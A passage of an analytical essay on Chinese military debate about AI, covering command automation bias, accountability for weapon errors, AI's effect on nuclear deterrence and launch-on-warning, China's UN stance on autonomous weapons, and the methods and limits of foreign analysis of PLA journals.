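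The standard position assumes that human and machine correct each other. If the machine repeats the commander's opinion with added statistics, the commander still makes the final decision but loses an independent check, and probably feels more certain. Subordinates who are afraid to contradict a superior would make the problem worse. The warning is among the most useful things *PLA Daily* has printed on AI because it describes how human control can fail even when everyone follows the formal rules.

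### Who answers for a mistake

*China Military Science* published on AI and the law of armed conflict in its second issue of 2018. Metcalf's translations show how other PLA authors have treated the legal questions since. In 2020, two writers in *PLA Daily* called the attribution of responsibility perhaps the most criticized ethical issue in intelligentized warfare. If a weapon misjudges a target because of a design flaw, a program defect or an operator's error, then designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors all share the blame, which makes it hard to hold any of them accountable. This is hard to reconcile with the standard claim that the commander is responsible.

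In 2019, AI specialists at the Academy of Military Science similarly asked who is accountable when an intelligent weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake. Their concerns also included leaks of personnel data through commercial AI and a superintelligence that might enslave humanity. *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law* (2019), a Chinese legal analysis published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that every new military technology has challenged the law of armed conflict, and that the law has arguably evolved in response.

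### Why AI worries China's nuclear strategists

Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons comes from civilian scholars as well as from the PLA. Its central argument runs as follows:

1. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. It has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed. To deter an attack, enough Chinese missiles must survive a first strike to hit back.
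2. Many of those missiles survive by moving or hiding, on road-mobile launchers and submarines. AI could search satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals far faster than human analysts, and might follow a launcher from one hiding place to the next.
3. Better tracking could leave very few survivors. If an attacker destroys 60 of 100 missiles, 40 remain. If it destroys 95, five remain, and American missile defenses that could not stop 40 might stop five.
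4. In a crisis, leaders who fear such a loss have a reason to launch on warning, meaning after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land.
5. That leaves only minutes, so the military has a reason to let software process the warning data. If the warning is false, China could fire first while its leaders sincerely believe they are retaliating.

The numbers in the third step are hypothetical, but Chinese military researchers have expressed the fear behind them. Chris Buckley of *The New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and published his findings on 23 November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could help the United States cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Stanciuc does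 not say where the estimate was published, so it should count as the two researchers' view and not that of *China Military Science*.

The review documents a Chinese fear of American AI. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, points out that the review does not show that AI can already find mobile or hidden missiles, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. The fear may also be exaggerated. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared their fears to the "missile gap" that Americans once imagined with the Soviet Union. Even an exaggerated fear can lead China to build more missiles or put its forces on higher alert.

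Some Chinese scholars reject the argument. Richter, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, describes analysts who think that drones with conventional warheads could not destroy hardened silos and lack the range to hunt launchers in remote mountains. Others doubt that any navy could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the submarines' patrol areas. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two civilian scholars, concluded that AI would strengthen conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear stability. AI has improved enormously since then, so any doubts about what software can recognize hold up less well than the doubts about silos and submarines, which rest on the strength of concrete and the size of the ocean.

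Richter reports that some Chinese experts expect AI to improve nuclear early warning by separating real alarms from false ones, giving leaders more time. Others answer that AI would have few examples of nuclear warning to learn from, and that an enemy could poison the data or fake a video of a leader. The US Defense Department believes that China is building sensors in space and on the ground that would let it launch on warning. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology say that a fast cyberattack could paralyze nuclear systems before anyone knew who was responsible, which would increase the pressure to fire.

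Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, also warns that conventional and nuclear forces may share the same command and communication systems, so an attack meant to weaken one could look like an attack on the other. Yuan cites a study reporting that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines worldwide. If so, China is pursuing the kind of capability that its own scholars call destabilizing.

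### What China says officially

China's diplomats have a position on autonomous weapons that is separate from the PLA's theoretical debate. In a 2018 paper submitted to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, China listed five basic characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China said that year that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a second paper, in 2022, it called weapons with the five characteristics "unacceptable" and proposed prohibiting them and having states regulate the rest.

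The definition is very narrow. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Chinese state company demonstrated a swarm system in which one operator directed up to 96 drones. The company said the drones could identify targets and divide up tasks by themselves. If the operator can call the drones back, the system falls outside the definition, however little the operator does during the attack.

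A defender of the Chinese proposal would call it a workable first step. Kania observed in 2020 that the major militaries were unwilling to accept serious constraints on developing these weapons, because the weapons might later give them an advantage. A ban on weapons that nobody can stop might therefore be the only one they would all sign. It would cover the most frightening weapons and could give negotiators a basis for rules on the rest.

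Critics reply that no competent military wants a weapon it cannot switch off, so China would give up nothing under the ban and almost every useful system would remain unrestricted. China's conduct fits the critics' view better. The Lieber Institute notes that Beijing publishes no detailed procedures for the legal review of new weapons, and that outsiders can find little evidence of legal safeguards in the design of its drones. The ban would be more convincing as a first step if China disclosed something about the weapons it considers acceptable.

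Other official statements are less specific. China's position paper of December 2021, submitted to a UN review conference on conventional weapons, called on countries to follow "the principle of AI for good", obey humanitarian law and reduce civilian casualties. Metcalf quotes an assessment that such documents are "more aspirational than actionable". The Lieber Institute reported that by June 2026 China was saying at the UN talks that these weapons must remain under meaningful human control, and that it would support a binding treaty only when conditions were mature. China endorsed the declaration of the first international summit on responsible military AI in 2023, but not those of 2024 and February 2026. The United States did not endorse the 2026 declaration either.

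The diplomats' and the PLA theorists' positions conflict less than one might expect, because a swarm with a human on the loop would satisfy most of the theorists, fall outside the 2018 definition and arguably count as being under human control.

China has made a clearer commitment on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The agreement covers only the final decision, not the software that detects an attack, judges whether it is real and lists possible responses, so Chinese writers who want AI in early warning don't contradict it. Philip Reiner, of the Institute for Security and Technology, told *The New York Times* that nobody was handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI would shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

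According to Noude, no official talks had followed the 2024 agreement by late November 2026. Noude's article appeared four days after Xi hosted a summit with the United States and Russia in Shenzhen. The practical proposals have come from outside government. In September, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which an American and a Chinese author proposed steps their governments could take toward agreeing on acceptable uses. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported the same month on a US-China dialogue whose members want both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

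## How foreign analysts read the journal and what it can prove

Most of what outsiders know about these debates comes from a small community of analysts who read Chinese military texts. According to The National Interest's *No Easy Task*, a guide to the field, only a handful of studies explain how to evaluate a Chinese source, and English-language reports cite retired officers and military academics more often than senior commanders. Analysts still use a fairly standard method, and its weak points are easiest to see by following one article through it.

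### One article, step by step

In an article on the PLA's strategic guidelines in the first 2017 issue of *China Military Science*, Luo Derong called "system sabotage" the core combat method. Thomas featured the article prominently in his 2020 study, written at the research corporation MITRE for the US Army.

1. Obtain the issue, or at least its table of contents. Thomas could get no issue from before 1999 and none from after 2018, so his account misses whatever the journal printed outside those years.
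2. Select the articles. Thomas looked partly for "black swans", his term for articles of surprising importance. A reader who hunts for surprises will end up describing a more radical journal than the one its subscribers receive.
3. Translate them. Luo's main term can become "system sabotage", which suggests secret agents, or "system destruction", which suggests bombing. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, points out that 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". An author who doubts the 安全 of an AI weapon may fear accidents or hackers, and only the context shows which.
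4. Weigh the author's post and the publication's rank. Luo was a senior colonel and an associate professor at a political academy in Nanjing, so he could explain policy but not make it. Thomas nevertheless calls the article a "guiding light" for PLA planners.
5. Compare the article with official texts. Thomas found some of Luo's wording almost identical to that of the 2015 white paper on military strategy. The match suggests that Luo reported policy faithfully, but it also means that the article is no independent confirmation of the white paper. Where Luo goes further, he may be revealing part of the unpublished guidelines or giving his own opinion.
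6. Infer intent or capability. Thomas concludes from Luo and similar authors that "active defense", the PLA's principle of striking only after the enemy has struck, is becoming more offensive. That is a reasonable claim about intent. Nothing in the article shows whether the PLA could carry out the operations Luo recommends.

### What the titles show

Thomas also sorted the journal's titles by subject. His lists for 2013 to 2018 include the following.

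| Subject | Titles, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|
| Civil-military integration | 32 |
| Information operations and warfare | 23 |
| Mao Zedong | 19 |
| Sun Tzu | 13 |
| Cyber issues | 11 |
| Big data | 4 |
| Drones | 3 |
| The game of Go | 3 |
| Algorithm war | 1 |
| AI and the fog of war | 1 |
| AI and the law of armed conflict | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 |

The figures are a fair guide to what the party wanted officers to discuss. The number of titles on civil-military integration (the older translation of military-civil fusion) rose from 14 in the nine years before 2013 to 32 in the six years after, as Xi made the policy a national priority. AI was still a minor subject, with only four titles in 36 issues clearly about it, fewer than a quarter of the number on Mao.

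The counts can't support much more than that. Fourteen of the 19 titles on Mao appeared in 2013, the 120th anniversary of his birth, so they reflect the political calendar as much as any strategic interest. "Strategic Thinking in the Game of Go" came out in the last issue of 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so it is probably about the board game rather than AI. An article that discusses AI under a title about informatization would not be counted under AI.

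It is also impossible to work out what share of the journal any subject took up, because there is no total to compare the counts with. The 400-odd titles Thomas says he looked through must be only part of twenty years' output, since the journal printed fourteen articles on Sun Tzu in a single issue of 2004.

A bigger problem is that Thomas had no tables of contents after the sixth issue of 2018, and few translations of that year's articles. Xi had called for faster military intelligentization only in October 2017, so the lists end just when one would expect articles on the subject to become more common. To describe PLA thinking on AI, Thomas used *PLA Daily* articles from March 2018 to March 2020. His account of intelligentized warfare is therefore based mostly on the newspaper, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the journal.

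At one point, Thomas writes that the journal had covered AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things more than once. This is true of AI if one adds the individual titles together, but his own list has nothing on quantum information or the Internet of Things.

### Who can still read it

Foreign access has become harder since Thomas wrote, though China hasn't closed it off. Researchers abroad depend heavily on the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database that holds more than 90 percent of China's scholarly publications. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) reported that CNKI curtailed access for foreign universities on 1 April 2023, apparently on the orders of the security services. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*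 (2023) named Georgetown University among the institutions affected.

Bresnick works at CSET, which is based at Georgetown. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American think tank studies based on open Chinese sources had alarmed Beijing and helped prompt the restrictions. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data* says that the newspaper mentioned the center's work and that the center received notice of the change in March.

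Some access later returned. California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* reported that the government's audit had spared academic journals, although CNKI had removed some articles to check their copyright. SFU Library's *China Academic Journals*, a catalogue entry at a Canadian university, shows a subscription to the CNKI series on politics, military affairs and law, though this doesn't guarantee every issue of *China Military Science*. But a foreign reseller lists the journal, and Bloomberg's reporters read two of its articles from mid-2026, so an institution with money and Chinese-speaking staff can probably still get at least part of it. For many PLA books and internal periodicals, a University of Southern Denmark guide recommends that researchers travel to China, Taiwan or Hong Kong.

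The loss of more authoritative texts may be a bigger problem. Morris (2026) argues in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that the PLA's reorganization has left its older doctrinal books out of date and that the PLA has not released replacements. Rules from February 2025 also forbid people to post undisclosed information about weapons tests, exercises and unit structure online. In his view, newspapers and journals are too vague about wartime use, or too full of political jargon, to fill the gap. He fears that weaker analysts will fall back on mirror-imaging, which means assuming China would do what they would do themselves.

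Morris wants Washington to reopen its public translation service, once known as the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, perhaps through the Library of Congress. This would help with texts that foreigners can still obtain, but not with those the PLA withholds. Outsiders have had even less information about China in the past. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) quotes the journalist Edgar Snow, who wrote in 1962 that the gaps in outside knowledge of China "seem limitless", despite his extraordinary access to Mao's circle.

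### Weak, or pretending to be weak?

Thomas's reading of the 2019 defense white paper is a good test of inference, the last step. He interpreted the paper's modest account of Chinese mechanization and technology as a use of the old stratagem "appear weak when strong".

Thomas's evidence is mainly other Chinese writing that sounds more advanced than the white paper. In 2015 a commentator named Wen Bing wrote in a party newspaper that informatized war had reached a stage of "smart manipulation", and a later Chinese book on electronic warfare ranked the PLA among the world's leading militaries. Thomas also noticed that the white paper left out familiar phrases such as "winning informatized local wars". But Wen's account of how war was changing doesn't contradict the white paper's account of how well the PLA was equipped, because a military can understand modern war and still own thousands of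 old vehicles.

A simpler explanation is that the PLA had not finished mechanizing when a government paper said so in July 2019. As Bresnick notes, Xi had given it until 2020 to achieve basic mechanization in a timetable set in October 2017, and the paper was consistent with that. Armed forces also have a reason to emphasize their backwardness when they want money, so the account could be slanted without being meant to deceive foreigners.

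Three kinds of evidence could help to decide the matter:

- Equipment counts. Satellite images and unit inventories from 2019 would show how many brigades still used obsolete vehicles, which tests the claim about mechanization directly.
- Texts for Chinese readers. If the modesty was for foreigners, officers should sound more confident when they write for each other. The domestic articles that Bresnick collected show the opposite, although they too are public. Secret assessments would be better evidence.
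- Behavior. Ten weeks after the white paper, China paraded a hypersonic missile and stealthy drones through Beijing, which is an odd way to hide one's strength.

On this evidence, the white paper's statements about mechanization were probably sincere, although nothing in the white paper can rule out that the PLA was hiding particular AI programs. The deception theory cannot be tested against Chinese statements, because an analyst who accepts it will read modest ones as concealment and boastful ones as intimidation.

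### The same literature as evidence of doubt

Bresnick asked what Chinese experts thought was holding their military back. He searched CNKI for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". After discarding irrelevant results, he read 130 articles in full, then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, engineers or researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and 12 came from civilian universities. *National Defense Technology* supplied the most articles, with nine, and *China Military Science* is not among the top sources.

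Most of the experts thought that the United States was ahead. They complained about untrustworthy AI, poor data, cyberattacks, sensors, communications, technical standards and testing. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that the navy still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others said that exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat, so a weapon trained on them might behave differently in war. Links to drones were slow and easy to jam, and underwater communications barely worked at long range. An official of a sensor industry association wrote that Chinese companies made many kinds of sensors, but of much lower quality than the best foreign ones.

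These articles show that the PLA's own research community doubted parts of the theory, but not how common the doubt was, because Bresnick picked these 59 of the 130 articles for discussing obstacles. The other 71 may have expressed confidence or been about something else. He also read recommendations as hidden criticism, assuming that authors who fear for their careers will write "we should improve testing" when they mean that testing is bad. That is often a sensible reading, but engineers also recommend research because they want funding to do it.

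Bresnick took his copy of the database on 30 March 2023, two days before the restrictions began, so the study would be harder to repeat now. The experts he studied wrote that AI could not grasp abstract ideas or reason beyond mathematical calculation, but today's language models plainly can. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, Chinese researchers have since built military models on top of models from the company DeepSeek to turn raw intelligence into finished reports and early warnings. Washington restricted chip exports in October 2022, after most of the articles had appeared, which made one of the obstacles worse. The shortage of combat data remains because China has not fought a war since.

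### Orthodox is not the same as authoritative

Analysts can judge similar texts very differently. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, call PLA writings on intelligentization "not authoritative" and note that the PLA had no formal plan for it. They still consider the writings useful because PLA writers agree on several themes, such as swarms, faster decisions and psychological dominance over enemy commanders.

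The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute sounded more impressed by Chai Shan's September 2025 essay in *PLA Daily* on the future of air warfare. The institute translated the essay and said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". An imprimatur is permission to print, and the phrase is accurate if it means no more than that.

Later coverage exaggerated the claim. The Washington Times (2026) called the essay "an internal Chinese military report", although its article named the newspaper that had published the essay. It also treated Chai's predictions as evidence of what the PLA was emphasizing and building, so readers who saw only this article would think that someone had obtained a secret plan.

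Bassler and Noon rely on agreement among authors, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the authors may be drawing on the same sources. If twenty officers paraphrase the same speech by Xi, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. The authors may also share American sources. Chai wrote about "mosaic warfare", "decision-centric warfare" and "algorithmic warfare", all terms that Americans used first. About a dozen of Bresnick's notes on the limits of AI cite a single Chinese article about the American military. Bassler and Noon couldn't tell whether China was near a revolution in warfare or merely following American ideas. But a borrowed idea can still be sincere, and its origin hardly matters if the PLA then spends money on it, as its procurement requests for AI suggest it does.

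### Selection, censorship and propaganda

Translators have limited time and tend to choose what seems new or alarming, so people who rely on English translations get a skewed sample. Analysts can correct for this by reading everything in a fixed period, as Takagi did with a year of *PLA Daily*, or by publishing their search terms, as Bresnick did. Bresnick's terms would still miss an article that used only the PLA's word for intelligentization and never mentioned AI by name. But because the terms are published, other researchers can find that gap and fill it, which they couldn't do if he had picked articles by instinct.

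Censorship distorts the texts in a more predictable direction. Authors have little to gain from admitting a weakness, so an admission deserves more weight than a boast, and silence on a subject proves very little. Admissions still call for some caution, because the party sometimes wants them. 吳 (2026) points out in *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋* that *PLA Daily* has repeatedly used the term "peace disease" since 2018 for the effects of decades without combat. The newspaper was criticizing officers to make them train harder, so it may have exaggerated the problem.

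Some skeptics suspect that the whole literature is propaganda for foreign readers. Bresnick replies that the articles address other Chinese specialists, whom the authors have little reason to mislead. Beijing's restrictions on access to the articles support his view, since a government that had planted them to frighten or reassure Americans would want Americans to read them. Analysts should read white papers more skeptically than a specialist journal, because the government issues them in English for a foreign audience.

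### From theory to performance

Even a sincere and correctly translated article describes how its author thinks the PLA should fight. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a CSIS report published in November, examines how well it might really fight. The researchers interviewed military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, including people who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. They found that China had improved in almost every area, but good equipment does not translate directly into effectiveness.

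Several of the weaknesses they describe are in areas where intelligentized warfare is supposed to bring the largest gains. They expect the PLA to struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody had planned for. PLA theorists want AI to deliver this kind of fast command cycle. They also doubt that the services can fight well together in a major war. A military commander and a political commissar share command of each unit, which could cause confusion or delay when the unit must act quickly. Corruption has also produced falsified training certificates and proficiency reports. Ma (2026), in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, quotes the report's finding that China "performed relatively poorly" even in its last major conflict, against Vietnam.

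The report has limits of its own. Its authors set out to find weaknesses because they thought other studies dwelt too much on strengths. They also say that any military, including the American one, would have serious trouble in a war between major powers. Most of their interviewees asked to remain anonymous. A foreign pilot or sailor can judge how a Chinese crew handles its aircraft or ship, but can't see how a headquarters would make decisions in wartime.

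The Takshashila Institution observes that PLA writings often treat AI as a quick way to make up for the military's lack of combat experience. Bresnick's experts explain that this may not work because the AI needs combat data, which the PLA lacks. Simulations, foreign wars and human experts can supply only some of that data.

Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, warns against taking comfort from such weaknesses. China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armored vehicles, built equipment for landing troops without a port, hardened dozens of air bases and rapidly expanded its missile forces. These projects are stronger evidence of intent than any article, because they cost a great deal of money and anyone with satellite images can check them. They reveal much less about AI, because satellite images can't show the software that chooses a target. This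 is one reason analysts of military AI depend so heavily on texts.

The most convincing studies combine the PLA's writings with what it has been seen doing. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, does this and concludes that the PLA is serious about preparing for war but has not yet reached its goal for 2027. In one of Tirk's examples, a 2024 exercise in Tanzania, the PLA moved a roughly battalion-sized force there by air and sea, and specialists from its new Information Support Force linked the command posts to a theater headquarters in China. The exercise shows that the PLA can build a long-distance network in peacetime, in a friendly country. In the war its theorists describe, the PLA would have to keep such a network running while an enemy jammed and hacked it.
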